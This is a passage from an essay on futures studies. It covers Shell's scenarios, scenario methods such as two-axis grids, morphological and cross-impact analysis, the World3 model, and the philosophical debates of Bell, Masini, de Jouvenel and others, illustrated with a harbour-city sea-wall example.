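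One part of the story may partly reflect hindsight. Wack links the image of Shell as a canoeist approaching "the rapids" to the 1973 scenarios, but Jefferson says the term first appeared in a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the crisis began.

It is harder to show that Shell acted on the scenarios. Wack estimated that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on the 1972 set. He thought the 1973 set worked much better because it met managers' deepest concerns, and wrote that that October's events won over any remaining doubters. He credited the scenarios with helping Shell to decentralise and adjust faster afterwards, but he was describing his own work and had no comparison with a Shell that lacked scenarios. The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that they affected the company's operating strategy at all. *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*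 (Turnbull, 2022) replies, using Wack's papers, that they did, but its detailed evidence mostly concerns the British government, which Shell warned about the coming crisis.

The clearest documented effect of the scenarios on investment was Shell's expensive purchase in 1973 of half of Gulf General Atomics, a maker of nuclear reactors. Shell bought the stake partly because its early scenarios had pointed towards coal and nuclear power, and sold it in 1981 after deciding that the reactor could not be built profitably. Jefferson also reports that the planners expected in a 1976 update that nuclear power would approach half of electricity generation by 1990, when it actually supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity. They did better on solar panels in 1977, when they expected steep falls in cost but no major effect until the first decades of the twenty-first century.

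These results matter for Wack's central distinction because a predetermined element is a very confident forecast, and it can be wrong like any other. Rain flows down the Ganges whatever people decide, but a price rise that depends on producers' choices is much less settled. Burt and Wright, in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, complain that later writers have paid little attention to the idea. That is a pity, because predetermined elements are the part of Shell's scenarios that outsiders can most easily check.

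Accounts of the later years also conflict. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that Shell's senior leaders took more ownership of the later scenarios, which had a far deeper effect than the early ones. But Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, a history by two former Shell employees, found that top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that Shell nearly closed the scenario team at least three times. Both accounts can be true if the scenarios' influence varied over time, but neither measures that influence.

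Shell also had its own reasons for telling these stories. In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson (2020) studied the scenario archive at Oxford and repeatedly found a contrast between a harmonious world of open markets and a declining world of state control. Andersson argues that the scenarios helped Shell defend its position when oil-producing countries were taking control of their oil and Western governments were considering more regulation. The scenarios could still be right about the oil market. But any set of scenarios can steer people towards one future even when that future isn't presented as likely, so readers have reason to ask who chose the alternatives.

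### The two-axis method

The four-way grid that disappointed Wack later became the best-known way of making scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers write that such grids were never central at Shell, and that people associate them with it because of Peter Schwartz. He ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s and then promoted them at a consultancy, Global Business Network. The usual steps are:

1. Choose a decision and a date, such as the height of the coastal city's sea wall and the year 2075.
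2. List the forces that could affect the result, including the rate of sea-level rise, the tax base, the port and the price of insurance.
3. Rate each force for importance and uncertainty. Treat the important but fairly certain ones as common to every scenario.
4. Pick two forces that are both important and uncertain, and name two contrasting outcomes for each.
5. Cross them to get four combinations, and write an account of how each could come about.
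6. Test the options in all four, and choose signposts, which are observable indicators that would show which future is unfolding.

For the sea wall, the group might cross the speed of sea-level rise with who pays for flood defences.

| | National government pays | City pays alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow rise** | The city builds a high wall that it may never need | The city repairs its old defences piece by piece |
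| **Fast rise** | The city raises the wall and keeps the harbour | The tax base shrinks as the cost grows, and the city gives up the harbour |

The council could learn from this that a wall with foundations strong enough for it to be raised later does reasonably well in three of the four cases, and that in the fourth, money is a bigger problem than engineering. The signposts would be tide-gauge readings and national budget decisions.

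The method is popular because a group can finish the grid in a workshop and remember the result. Its main fault is that it oversimplifies. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each allow 32 combinations, but the grid keeps only four, and the group tends to stop discussing whatever it left off the axes. The axes also need to be roughly independent. If a fast rise would almost certainly force the national government to pay, one of the four boxes describes a very unlikely future, yet it gets as much space as the others. And if each axis runs from good to bad, the group ends up with one very good future, one very bad one and two mixtures, which tell it little it didn't know.

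### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis keeps more of the uncertainties. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s, partly to find new designs for jet engines, and futures researchers later used it to build scenarios. The analyst lists the dimensions of a problem and the values each could take, rules out pairs of values that cannot occur together, and keeps the combinations that contain none of those pairs.

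Take three dimensions for the harbour city in 2075, with three values each.

| Sea-level rise | Port | Insurance in the harbour district |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Stays | Private |
| Medium | Shrinks | State-backed |
| Fast | Moves | None |

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Suppose the group decides that four pairs are inconsistent: a fast rise with private insurance, a slow rise with no insurance, a slow rise with a port that moves, and a port that stays with no insurance. That leaves 17 combinations: four with a slow rise, eight with a medium rise and five with a fast one. The group can pick a few that differ widely and write a scenario for each.

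With so few dimensions, checking all 27 combinations directly would be just as quick, but checking pairs saves work on larger problems. Ten dimensions with three values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs to check, because there are 45 pairs of dimensions and nine pairs of values for each.

Checking values in pairs can miss contradictions that involve three values. A city might be able to afford any two of a new wall, a new port and a new rail line, but not all three. People also rule out pairs they find unlikely, although the method only allows them to rule out impossible ones. This builds their expectations into the analysis and may remove the surprise they needed to consider. The method gives equal weight to all the combinations that remain, however likely or unlikely they are.

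### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis estimates how the probability of one event would change if others occurred. It grew out of a weakness in Delphi, whose panels estimated each event's probability without estimating these effects. Theodore Gordon, who had run the 1964 study with Helmer, first used the idea in a game called Future. In 1968, he and H. Hayward published a version for computers.

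In cross-impact analysis, a panel estimates the probability of each event, and then how that probability would change if each of the other events happened. The answers fill a square table. According to the Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method*, the first programs using this table picked an event at random, decided by chance whether it occurred, adjusted the probabilities of the events it affected, and went on until they had decided every event. They repeated this process many times and counted how often each event occurred.

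The estimates have to fit together. Let A be "insurers abandon the harbour district by 2045" and B be "the port moves upriver by 2045". Either A happens or it doesn't, so the overall probability of B must be the average of its probabilities in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

$$P(B)=P(B\mid A)\,P(A)+P(B\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose a panel gives P(A) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.3 and P(B | A) = 0.5. Then

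$$0.3=0.5\times0.5+P(B\mid\text{not }A)\times0.5$$

so P(B | not A) must be 0.1. The panel has no choice about this number once it has given the other three. If it says instead that P(B | A) = 0.7, then P(B | not A) would have to be −0.1. No probability can be negative, so the panel has contradicted itself. With these values of P(A) and P(B), it can put P(B | A) no higher than 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

A panel member asked for the chance that the port moves can easily picture the world as it is now, with insurers still in the district, and answer 0.3. That is an estimate of P(B | not A), the chance that the port moves if insurers stay. If the chance is 0.7 when insurers leave, and there is a 0.5 chance that they leave, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. The two judgements are then consistent, and the member misread the first question. An analyst can find this out by asking about the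 contradiction, but not by letting a program adjust the figures automatically.

The consistent version also gives a probability for every combination:

| | Port moves | Port stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurers leave** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Insurers remain** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A two-axis grid would give these four futures equal space, even though one is nine times as likely as another. The table also fixes the probability that insurers leave if the port moves, which must be 0.25/0.30, or about 83%. A panel that estimates the conditional probabilities in each direction separately will often give inconsistent answers. The number of estimates also grows quickly with the number of events. Ten events require 90 conditional estimates, of which only 45 can be chosen freely.

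A set of probability estimates can be inconsistent even if the estimates for every pair of events are consistent. For example, a forecaster might give three events a 50% chance each and say that no two can happen together. The estimates for any two of the events are consistent, since one can happen exactly when the other doesn't. But the three chances add up to 150%, and the chances of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 100%.

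The figures are also easy to misuse in policy. Suppose the city offers state-backed insurance and cuts the chance that insurers leave from 0.5 to 0.2. The formula gives a chance of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 that the port moves, down from 0.3. This result is right only if the port would move because the insurers left. If faster sea-level rise would cause both to leave, keeping the insurers would not make the port any more likely to stay. The panel's estimates can be the same in both cases, so planners need a theory of what causes what before using the estimates to compare policies.

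### *The Limits to Growth*

A world model contains such a theory in the form of equations. The most famous is World3, which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens used in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to the Club of Rome, an international group. The model developed from the work of Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer. According to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), World3 links population, births and deaths, industrial output, food, services, non-renewable resources and pollution.

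The model consists of stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down over time, and flows, which add to them or reduce them. If a country has a stock of 100 factories, builds seven in a year and loses five to wear, it ends the year with 102. With more factories it can produce more and build more the next year, and this positive feedback leads to exponential growth. But as the best mines run out, the country needs more of its output to extract each tonne of metal. If this leaves enough for only four new factories a year, fewer than wear out, the stock starts to shrink. Delays make this reversal sharper. Pollution may take years to harm crops or health, so the economy can go into what the authors called overshoot, growing well past a sustainable level before anyone sees the damage.

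Each run in *The Limits to Growth* showed what the model produced from 1900 to 2100 under one set of assumptions. In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in how the world worked, growth ended in the twenty-first century when resources became scarce, and industry, food and population then declined. With twice the resources, growth lasted longer and pollution caused the collapse. Adding pollution control, better farming and birth control delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it before 2100. The model stabilised only in runs that also limited population and industrial growth from 1975. Starting those limits in 2000 was too late to stabilise it.

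A simpler calculation explains why extra resources helped so little. If a resource would last *s* years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r*, it lasts

$$T=\frac{\ln(1+rs)}{r}$$

years. The standard run started with a 250-year supply at the 1970 rate. With growth of 4% a year, that would last about 60 years, and a 500-year supply would last about 76. Doubling the resource buys only 16 years.

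In 1973, Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman and colleagues at the University of Sussex published a long critique, *Models of Doom*. They argued that many of the equations rested on little data, that global averages hid the differences between rich and poor regions, and that the model left out many of the ways people respond to scarcity, such as switching materials when prices rise. In their most telling test, they assumed that technical progress would improve resource supplies and pollution control by one or two per cent every year, and the collapse came much later or not at all.

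In the formula above, how long the supply lasts depends heavily on how fast technology cuts the amount of the resource needed for each unit of output. If the cut is 2% a year, use grows by only 2%, and the 250-year supply lasts about 90 years. If it is 4% a year, use stays constant and the supply lasts the full 250 years. Above about 4.4%, the supply never runs out, because use falls fast enough that total use stays below what is in the ground.

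The *Limits to Growth* team replied in the same volume that the Sussex group had assumed progress that continued at a steady rate forever, cost nothing and had no side effects, while their own runs had allowed for large but finite improvements. The objection is fair, because real improvements need investment and some run into physical limits. But both sides still relied on an assumption about technology over a century, which the model cannot test because the assumption is one of its inputs. Like a set of scenarios, World3 is good at showing what follows from a view of technology but poor at showing which view is right.

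In the book's standard run, the decline came after 2000, though critics have sometimes dismissed the book because the world had not run out of resources by then. Several researchers have since compared the runs with data. Graham Turner's earlier comparisons found the closest match with a run that ended in collapse. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) used a later version of the model and four runs: business as usual, business as usual with twice the resources, rapid technical progress, and a deliberately stabilised world. The data matched the doubled-resources and technical-progress runs about equally well and the stabilised world least. The doubled-resources run ends in a sharp decline and the technical-progress run in a moderate one. In an account for the Club of Rome, Herrington explains that these two runs could not be told apart because several of their variables diverge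 significantly only after 2020.

That limits what the match can show. All the runs start from the same history of growth, and a model can follow that history closely while being wrong about what ends the growth. A straight line through the same data might have fit nearly as well up to 2020. The close fit is evidence against the view that the model was too crude to follow the world economy for fifty years, but it gives little reason to expect a collapse.

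In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data. Their run showed the same overshoot and collapse as the original standard run, beginning within about a decade, but most peaks were higher and came a few years later. Growth through the 2030s would therefore be strong evidence against this version of the model, unless its users recalibrated it and moved the peaks again.

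## 1964 to 2005: the theory of the field in de Jouvenel, Amara, Masini and Bell

Researchers can compare the runs of World3 with data up to the present, but they have no data for later years, and every method of studying the long-range future has this problem. A historian who thinks that a port once moved can look for the old quays, while a forecaster who thinks that it will move by 2075 has no such remains to examine. Facioni (2025), in *What Constitutes a “Good” Prevision*, traces the difficulty to David Hume, who argued in 1748 that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow.

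Between 1964 and 2005, Bertrand de Jouvenel, Roy Amara, Eleonora Barbieri Masini and Wendell Bell tried to work out what people can reasonably claim about the future itself. By contrast, the futurist James Dator concludes that nobody can study the future, because it does not exist. Voros, in *On the philosophical foundations of futures research*, agrees with him that futures researchers study "images of the future", the ideas about the future that people hold today, which can be observed. But a council choosing the height of a sea wall wants to know about the sea, and it can't learn that from a survey of what residents expect.

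### De Jouvenel and conjecture

De Jouvenel, one of the outsiders in RAND's 1964 study, published *L'Art de la conjecture* the same year. He distinguished *facta* (things done) from *futura* (things to come). People can find out about the past, but they can only conjecture about the future, which they can still change.

A conjecture is an opinion, and de Jouvenel wanted forecasters to publish their reasoning along with their conclusions so that other people could look for the weak step. For example, if a planner expects a city's port to move because ships are getting bigger, an engineer can reply that the city could dredge a deeper channel.

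De Jouvenel used the word *futuribles* for the possible futures that people can imagine and find plausible. *Some thoughts on terminology, the past and the possible futures* (Masini, 2012) traces the idea to Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century theologian who tried to reconcile God's knowledge of the future with human free will. De Molina thought that God could know every possible future without limiting anyone's freedom, but de Jouvenel's forecasters can consider only the futures they think of.

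De Jouvenel also rejected the word "futurology" because he feared it would lead people to expect scientific results about the future. Ossip Flechtheim had coined the word in 1943, hoping to found a science. Masini agrees with de Jouvenel, but she quotes passages showing that Flechtheim also expected futurology to rely heavily on interpretation and speculation, so the two men disagreed less than the argument over the name suggests.

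His rule about publishing reasons is more useful. It would have helped with the 1964 study, whose organisers regretted not pressing harder for the reasons behind minority views. But it doesn't settle how good the reasons must be before anyone should believe the conclusion.

### Amara's three premises

In 1981, Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future in California, set out three premises for the field in the magazine *The Futurist*: the future is not predetermined, it is not predictable, and people's choices can influence it. The premises are largely independent, though they can look like steps in a single argument.

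A system can be determined and still be unpredictable. A computer model of the weather follows fixed equations, yet two runs that start from almost identical temperatures can differ completely after a few weeks. So the second premise could be true even if the first were false. The third could be true as well, because even if earlier causes fixed the council's vote to build a sea wall, the harbour would stay dry because of that vote and would have flooded without it. Futures researchers therefore don't have to settle the dispute about free will before giving advice.

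Amara's second premise makes sense only as a denial of complete predictability. If it meant that nothing about the future is predictable, it would conflict with the third premise, because the council can protect the harbour only if it can predict that a wall of a certain height will hold back the water. *Some fundamental philosophical, psychological and intellectual assumptions*, an essay on the basis of futures studies, lists the missing assumption, that society is stable enough for the past to be a guide. Amara didn't expect much precision, though. Voros quotes his 1978 remark that researchers could apply the familiar tools of science to the future "only in their most primitive forms".

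### Masini on extrapolation, utopia and vision

Masini, an Italian sociologist, taught futures studies at the Gregorian University in Rome and became president of the World Futures Studies Federation in 1980. In her short memoir *Cosa ho imparato dagli studi sul futuro* (Masini, 2022), she argues for combining exploratory work with normative work, which starts from a goal. She contrasts this approach with extrapolation and utopia.

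Extrapolation carries existing trends forward. A port that loses 2% of its trade every year will have about 60% of today's trade after 25 years if nobody intervenes. A utopia is a society that somebody wants but cannot connect to the present. Thomas More named his imaginary island Utopia, from the Greek for "no place". A vision also starts from a desirable future, but the people who hold it look for a way to get there from the present. To create the tidal park, the council might start buying houses in the harbour district now, as their owners decide to leave.

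This approach comes from the French philosopher Gaston Berger, who called it *prospective*. For Masini, it combines knowledge of the past and present with the will to build something different. It also takes intuition, especially for what de Jouvenel called "facts that carry the future", present developments that may lead to larger changes. Masini describes this as rigorous observation from several disciplines. But she offers no rule for telling such a fact from a passing fashion, and examples are easy to find in hindsight.

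Masini thinks futures studies should draw on many disciplines, keep several desirable futures open and include the people who will have to act. She regards those people as the experts on the subject in a scenario exercise, and the futurist as an expert only on method. She also wants futurists to look for concepts outside the West, because a term such as "foresight" belongs to the culture that produced it. For example, she cites the Indian writer Ashis Nandy, who argues that a Third World utopia has to start from the suffering people have inflicted on one another, an idea that a European planner who starts from economic growth may never consider.

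She holds that the field cannot be free of values, partly because of its purpose. People look ahead to find out what they hope for and fear, so they have to judge what is good. Better methods can reduce the researcher's subjectivity but never remove it. She also argues that people today must not decide the lives of those not yet born and then plead ignorance of the consequences.

These are good reasons to think that values affect which futures people study and recommend, but they don't show that values affect the truth of every forecast. A council that cares about poor tenants will ask who lives in the flooded streets, and one that cares about trade will ask about the docks, but the sea will reach the same height in either case. A forecaster's hopes may bias an estimate of that height, but other people can look for that error and correct it.

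Masini also repeats Berger's comparison of foresight to a car's headlights, which must reach further the faster the car goes. People in a rapidly changing society likewise need to look far ahead, but rapid change also makes the future harder to foresee.

### Bell's *Foundations of Futures Studies*

In *Creativity, Skepticism, and Visioning the Future*, the American sociologist Wendell Bell (2005) recalls that he wasn't sure he belonged at his first World Futures Studies Federation conference, in 1986. About ten years after that conference, he published the most systematic theory of the field, in two volumes. In the first, *Foundations of Futures Studies Volume 1* (Bell, 2003), he covers the field's history, purposes, assumptions and methods, and argues that the field can be a science.

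Bell lists nine purposes of futures studies. Peter Bishop, reviewing the book for *Actuarial Futures* (1998), complained that its lists lack structure and suggested separating knowledge from action. Under that division, six purposes are mainly about knowledge. Futurists study possible futures, probable futures and people's images of the future. They examine what justifies claims about the future and what justifies judgements of value, and they interpret the past to give people a sense of direction in the present. The other three purposes are about action. Futurists combine knowledge and values to design policies, help more people take part in shaping the future, and sometimes argue publicly for a future they prefer.

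He also lists nine key assumptions. Time runs in one direction, and some things that will exist have never existed before. People have to think about the future in order to act, and knowledge of the future is the most useful knowledge they can have. There are no facts about the future. It is not totally predetermined, and people can influence it to some degree. Because the parts of the world depend on one another, futurists need to look across disciplines. Some futures are better than others.

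Two of these assumptions create the problem Bell spends most of his effort on. If the most useful knowledge is about the future, and there are no facts about the future, people seem to lack the knowledge they need most. Part of his answer is that many relevant things exist now. These include people's beliefs, plans and hopes, and what he calls dispositionals, which are capacities a thing has even if nobody ever sees them in action. A glass on a shelf is breakable even if it never breaks, and engineers can test today whether a wall would withstand a two-metre surge.

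The rest of Bell's answer is critical realism, a theory of knowledge that he took largely from the philosopher Alan Musgrave. Critical realists hold that the world exists independently of what anyone thinks about it, but that people's knowledge of it is always fallible. They don't require people to prove a claim before believing it. A person has good enough reason to believe a claim if it has survived serious attempts to refute it, and believing it was still reasonable even if it later turns out to be false. Bell thinks this standard works in much the same way for claims about the past, the present and the future.

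It is a higher standard than Bishop and Hines's criterion of plausibility, which a story can meet before anyone has tried to refute it.

### The test applied to a forecast

The population forecast by RAND's 1964 panel is a good case for Bell's test, because a critic can apply the test with information available in 1964 and then compare the result with what happened.

1. State the claim precisely. The panel's median forecast was a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000.
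2. Work out what the claim requires. The population in 1964 was about 3.3 billion and growing by about 2% a year. To reach 5.1 billion in 36 years, it would have to grow by an average of

$$\left(\frac{5.1}{3.3}\right)^{1/36}-1\approx 1.2\%$$

   a year. If growth slowed steadily from 2%, it would have to fall to about half a per cent by 2000.

3. Look for evidence against it. Growth had sped up since 1950. Vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides were cutting death rates in poor countries, while the panel expected death rates to fall slowly. Most of the women who would have children over the next two decades were already alive.
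4. Compare it with rival claims. In 1958, the United Nations had published a middle projection of about 6.3 billion for 2000.
5. Decide whether believing it is reasonable. The panel's figure needed a sharp slowdown for which there was little evidence, so a careful reader in 1964 should have preferred the UN's figure.

The population in 2000 was about 6.1 billion, so the panel's number was wrong. By Bell's standard the panel was also wrong to believe it, and a critic could have used his test to reach that correct verdict in 1964. Critical realism therefore does not merely excuse forecasters who get things wrong.

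Population is an easy case, though, because critics in 1964 had records, a theory of how populations change and a competing projection. They had almost nothing comparable to use against the same study's forecast of a high-IQ machine by 1990. A claim can survive criticism because it is good or because nobody knows enough to criticise it. Bell's test is useful only if people suspend judgement in the second case.

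A verdict of "reasonable" or "unreasonable" is also less informative than a probability. Facioni recommends the approach of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who, like Ramsey and Savage, treated probabilities as subjective. Someone using it in 1964 could have given a population below 5.5 billion a 10% chance instead of rejecting the panel's figure. They would still have needed Bell's test, because the evidence in steps two to four makes 10% a better answer than 60%.

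Facioni also discusses a debate in the philosophy of science that raises doubts about Bell's claim that beliefs about the past and the future differ little. Carl Hempel held that every adequate explanation of an event could have served as a prediction of it. Michael Scriven replied with the example of a form of paralysis that only syphilis causes. If a patient has the paralysis, doctors can explain it by the earlier infection. But only a small share of people with syphilis develop it, so nobody could have predicted it for that patient. Similarly, historians may explain very well why the 1973 oil crisis happened in October, but people who understood the causes equally well in September could not have predicted the month. Bell can accept this and still say that the same standard of justification applies to both kinds of belief, though forecasts will meet it less often than explanations do.

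### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People may change what they do because of a forecast. The sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948 how a rumour that a sound bank will fail can cause the failure by leading depositors to withdraw their money. A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If a forecaster announces that the harbour will flood by 2050 and the council builds a wall, the harbour may stay dry.

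Gordon and Helmer tried to solve this by looking for a probability that would still be correct after the panel had announced it. Bell instead calls a prediction presumptively true if people had good reason to accept it when it was made, and terminally true if the event then happens. The flood warning was presumptively true and terminally false, and the council was right to act on it. The rumour about the bank was presumptively false, since the bank was sound, but became terminally true. Scoring the two forecasts only by their outcomes would rank the rumour above the warning.

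The distinction works best if the forecaster states the condition, as in "if the council builds nothing, the harbour will flood by 2050". Building a wall then doesn't refute the forecast, but it does make the forecast harder to check. Nobody will see the harbour without the wall, so people have to rely on indirect evidence. If a tide gauge records a surge in 2049 that would have gone over the old defences, the forecast was probably right. If nearby harbours of the same height have no wall and stay dry, it was probably wrong.

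Without such evidence, a forecaster could cite any disaster that didn't happen as proof that people listened. The year 2000 computer problem is a disputed example. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits, and few serious failures followed. Countries that spent much less also had few failures, which suggests that some of the warnings were exaggerated. But those countries used a lot of software that others had already repaired, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. Warnings about AI raise the same problem. Forecasters can reduce such disputes by stating in advance who would have to do what to prevent the event.

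Bell saw this influence on events as one of the purposes of futures research. Voros reports that Bell regarded the field as an "action science" because its results are supposed to inform decisions and therefore, unlike a physicist's forecast of an eclipse, to alter what they describe.

### Can people judge preferable futures objectively?

Bell argues in *Foundations of Futures Studies Volume 2* (Bell, 2004) that people can judge objectively which futures are preferable. Many social scientists would accept his account of forecasts but still say that preferences are a matter of taste.

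Bell uses a method from the philosopher Keekok Lee. Nobody can deduce what people ought to do from facts alone, but facts can support such a judgement roughly as evidence supports a hypothesis. The evidence must be serious and true, concern the same thing as the judgement, and be causally relevant to it. It must also be causally independent of the judgement, so that the judgement doesn't create its own evidence.

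Suppose someone says that the city should move people out of its lowest streets because floods there will kill them. Deaths are a serious reason, and engineers can check whether the floods are likely. The evidence must come from those streets, and living there must be what puts people in danger. An argument that the residents are unhappy would fail the test of independence if they were unhappy mainly because the council keeps saying that nobody should live there, since the council would then have produced the evidence for its own policy.

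This method exposes bad arguments, but it has to start from some value. Someone who doesn't care whether the residents die could accept all the evidence and reject the conclusion. Bell replies that some values are close to universal, because no society could last if its members put no value on staying alive or could never trust one another. But wide agreement doesn't make a value correct, since most societies accepted slavery for long periods. Bell himself devotes a chapter to which human values ought to change, so he can't treat agreement as the final test either.

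Bell applied similar ideas to politics. According to Stevenson (2024), he thought foresight could help people restrain their own harmful acts by making them consider the consequences, and he criticised the Bush administration for demonising its opponents as evil. Two governments that regard each other as evil might still agree that a war would kill a million people. Bell's approach is strongest in such cases, where a dispute that looks like a clash of values turns out to be partly about consequences.

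It helps less when people share values but rank them differently, as the harbour's residents may. Virmajoki (2026), in *The shining*, an article on the philosophy of futures studies, notes that philosophers are divided at this level too. John Rawls allowed inequalities only if they help the worst off, while Robert Nozick held that a distribution is just if it resulted from fair transactions. A follower of Rawls might tax the whole city to rehouse poor tenants, which a follower of Nozick might call unjust.

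Virmajoki also asks whose values should define a desirable future. Researchers can find out what people value today, but it seems arrogant to impose those values on people in 2100. Those people's own values may be more relevant, but nobody can ask them yet. He doesn't think philosophers can solve this by discovering what "desirable" really means, so researchers have to choose a definition that suits their study and state it.

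### Causal layered analysis

Sohail Inayatullah objects to predictive futures research on other grounds, arguing that its researchers treat language as a neutral description of the world and overlook how their own categories shape what they find. In 1998 he set out causal layered analysis, a method for examining those categories at four levels. He illustrates the method with medical errors.

| Layer | Account of the problem | Matching remedy |
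|---|---|---|
| Litany: the headlines and figures | Doctors make many serious mistakes | More training |
| Systemic causes | Staff communicate badly, or don't understand new equipment | Better procedures and hospital design |
| Worldview | Western medicine places doctors above nurses and nurses above patients | More power for patients, or other forms of medicine |
| Myth or metaphor | "Doctor knows best" | "Take charge of your health" |

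Workshop participants move down through the layers and back up, and can then write a different future for each account of the problem. Inayatullah, who doesn't regard any layer as the correct one, thinks that people need solutions at all four, because a new procedure will fail if the staff still believe that nobody should question a doctor.

Inayatullah's criticism of predictive research only partly applies to Bell. He describes predictive researchers as assuming a deterministic universe, an assumption Bell explicitly rejects. But his complaint about categories is fair, because Bell's test starts only once somebody has stated a claim. In the example above, it shows that 5.1 billion was a poor forecast, but not whether population was the right thing to worry about. Researchers could pass the test every time and still spend their careers on questions that suit their funders.

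Bell has a good reply, though, which is that a claim about somebody's worldview is also a claim about the world and needs evidence. Virmajoki presses this point against causal layered analysis. Researchers who say that the myth of the all-knowing doctor shapes how a hospital's staff think about its future usually rely on interviews or documents. He asks how they infer the myth from the words, and how they know that it influences the other layers. Some of these claims are testable. A hospital could give nurses on half of its wards the authority to stop a procedure and compare the number of errors. If the numbers didn't differ, that would count against hierarchy being an important cause of errors.

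Voros thinks that researchers should match their approach to the subject, and that it is a mistake to study shared meanings with methods designed for physical objects. This is sensible advice for choosing a method, but researchers who study either one still need to explain how a reader could find out that they were wrong.

### If scenarios are not predictions, what are they?

Bell thought that futurists make predictions and should drop their common claim that they do not. He defined a prediction as any statement about how the future might turn out, including conditional and uncertain statements. Bishop objected that this definition would erase the line between futurists, who stress how much depends on circumstances, and forecasters who give a single answer. The two disagreed mainly about the word "prediction", but other critics have asked what a scenario is if it predicts nothing.

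Lars Skålnes put this question in 2009 to the Finnish political scientist Heikki Patomäki, who had published scenarios of the world's next few decades. Patomäki is a critical realist. Critical realists who follow Roy Bhaskar, as he does, stress that societies are open systems, in which outside influences and human choices keep disturbing any regular pattern. Skålnes argued that if societies are that open, nobody can say anything useful about their future, and that Patomäki's scenarios implicitly treated societies as closed.

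Patomäki (2010) replies in *Exploring Possible, Likely and Desirable Global Futures* that no system is completely open or closed. Even the solar system is open to a degree, because passing stars disturb the comets at its edge, yet astronomers predict the movements of the planets very well. Societies are much more open, but they still have regularities that last for a while in particular places. Scenarios describe what existing structures could lead to, and people can roughly judge which are more likely.

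Patomäki makes such judgements himself. He gives 40 more years of free-market business as usual less than a 10% chance, and ranks his other scenarios by likelihood. He thinks the most likely is that a series of limited wars and economic crises will produce a movement to reform global institutions. Although he insists that scenarios are not predictions, his set includes a probabilistic forecast, and people can judge it as one.

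He also proposes revising the rankings with Bayes' theorem. If *A* is a scenario of growing rivalry between great powers and *O* is what the Obama administration did, then

$$P(A\mid O)=\frac{P(O\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(O\mid A)\,P(A)+P(O\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)}$$

Suppose that *A* starts at 30%, and that policies like Obama's are 60% likely if the world is heading for *A* and 40% likely if it isn't. Seeing such policies then raises the chance of *A* to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), or about 39%. If the policies are equally likely in both cases, the chance stays at 30%. Patomäki gets this last case wrong when he writes that policies compatible with both possibilities make *A* more likely because the world is already moving towards it. That movement may be separate evidence for *A*, but the policies add none.

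One of his conditional forecasts can now be checked. In 2010 he expected a quick but weak recovery from the financial crisis to be followed by business as usual, a growing financial bubble, and a bigger crash in the late 2010s or early 2020s. The world economy did shrink more sharply in 2020 than in 2009, but a pandemic was the cause, so the correct timing gives little support to the analysis behind the scenario.

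A scenario without a probability still contains claims of the form "if this happens, that will follow". People can check these claims by asking, for example, whether insurers have left other flooded districts and whether the tax base shrank when they did. A scenario in which every step can be checked in this way is more useful to a council than one that is only internally consistent.

Anna Leander had a different worry about Patomäki's work, that scenarios with the authority of science might narrow people's political imagination. Patomäki accepts that his choice of actors and turning points is selective, and invites others to write better scenarios. That answer is adequate for a debate among scholars, but a town that can afford only one set of scenarios may never see the alternatives.

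### Whether any of this is knowledge

Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Clardy (2021) argues in *What can we know about the future* that the results of futures studies cannot be knowledge by that definition. He calls them representations of the future and sorts them into five kinds: predictions, projections and forecasts, scenarios, visions, and structures for action. In *How to justify beliefs about the future*, Sonk (2015) disagrees, arguing that every unambiguous claim about the future must be either true or false, so a person can hold a justified belief about the future that is also true.

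The disagreement matters less than it seems to. Sonk's argument shows that somebody may know something about 2075, but not how anyone today could tell that person from someone who is confident but wrong. Clardy's conclusion is compatible with Bell's, because Bell promises only reasonable belief and Clardy recommends standards for making claims about the future more credible. Learning whether a forecast counts as knowledge would not help a council decide how far to rely on it.

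Virmajoki thinks that the field should spend less time on such questions. Futures researchers have worked without settling whether the future exists, just as physicists have worked without settling the ultimate nature of reality. He is particularly impatient with a dispute from about 2008 to 2010 over "integral futures", an approach that claims to combine all the others. Some of its supporters held that a method works well only if its user has reached a high enough stage of personal development. Virmajoki asks how anyone would identify those stages, and what would follow if someone at a lower stage produced useful results.

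He also rejects the idea that researchers can't study what they can't observe. Historians study events that no living person has witnessed, and evolutionary biologists reconstruct processes that took millions of years. Both work from indirect evidence, as futures researchers do. This comparison helps to show that the field is possible, but it understates the difficulty, because only past events have left traces. Geologists can date an ancient eruption from its ash, and several independent traces may point to the same eruption. For an event in 2075, researchers can study only the conditions that might lead to it, and those usually allow many outcomes, as Scriven's example of the paralysis shows.

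Virmajoki's own standard is that a method must be useful for its goal. He doesn't fault a workshop on cultural change for failing to produce a precise forecast, because it may have other aims. This is reasonable as long as someone checks whether the method achieves them. Council members who say that a scenario workshop prepared them for a flood may only feel better prepared. Checking would mean comparing their decisions with those of councils that never held such a workshop.

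## 1990 to the present: planning without agreed probabilities

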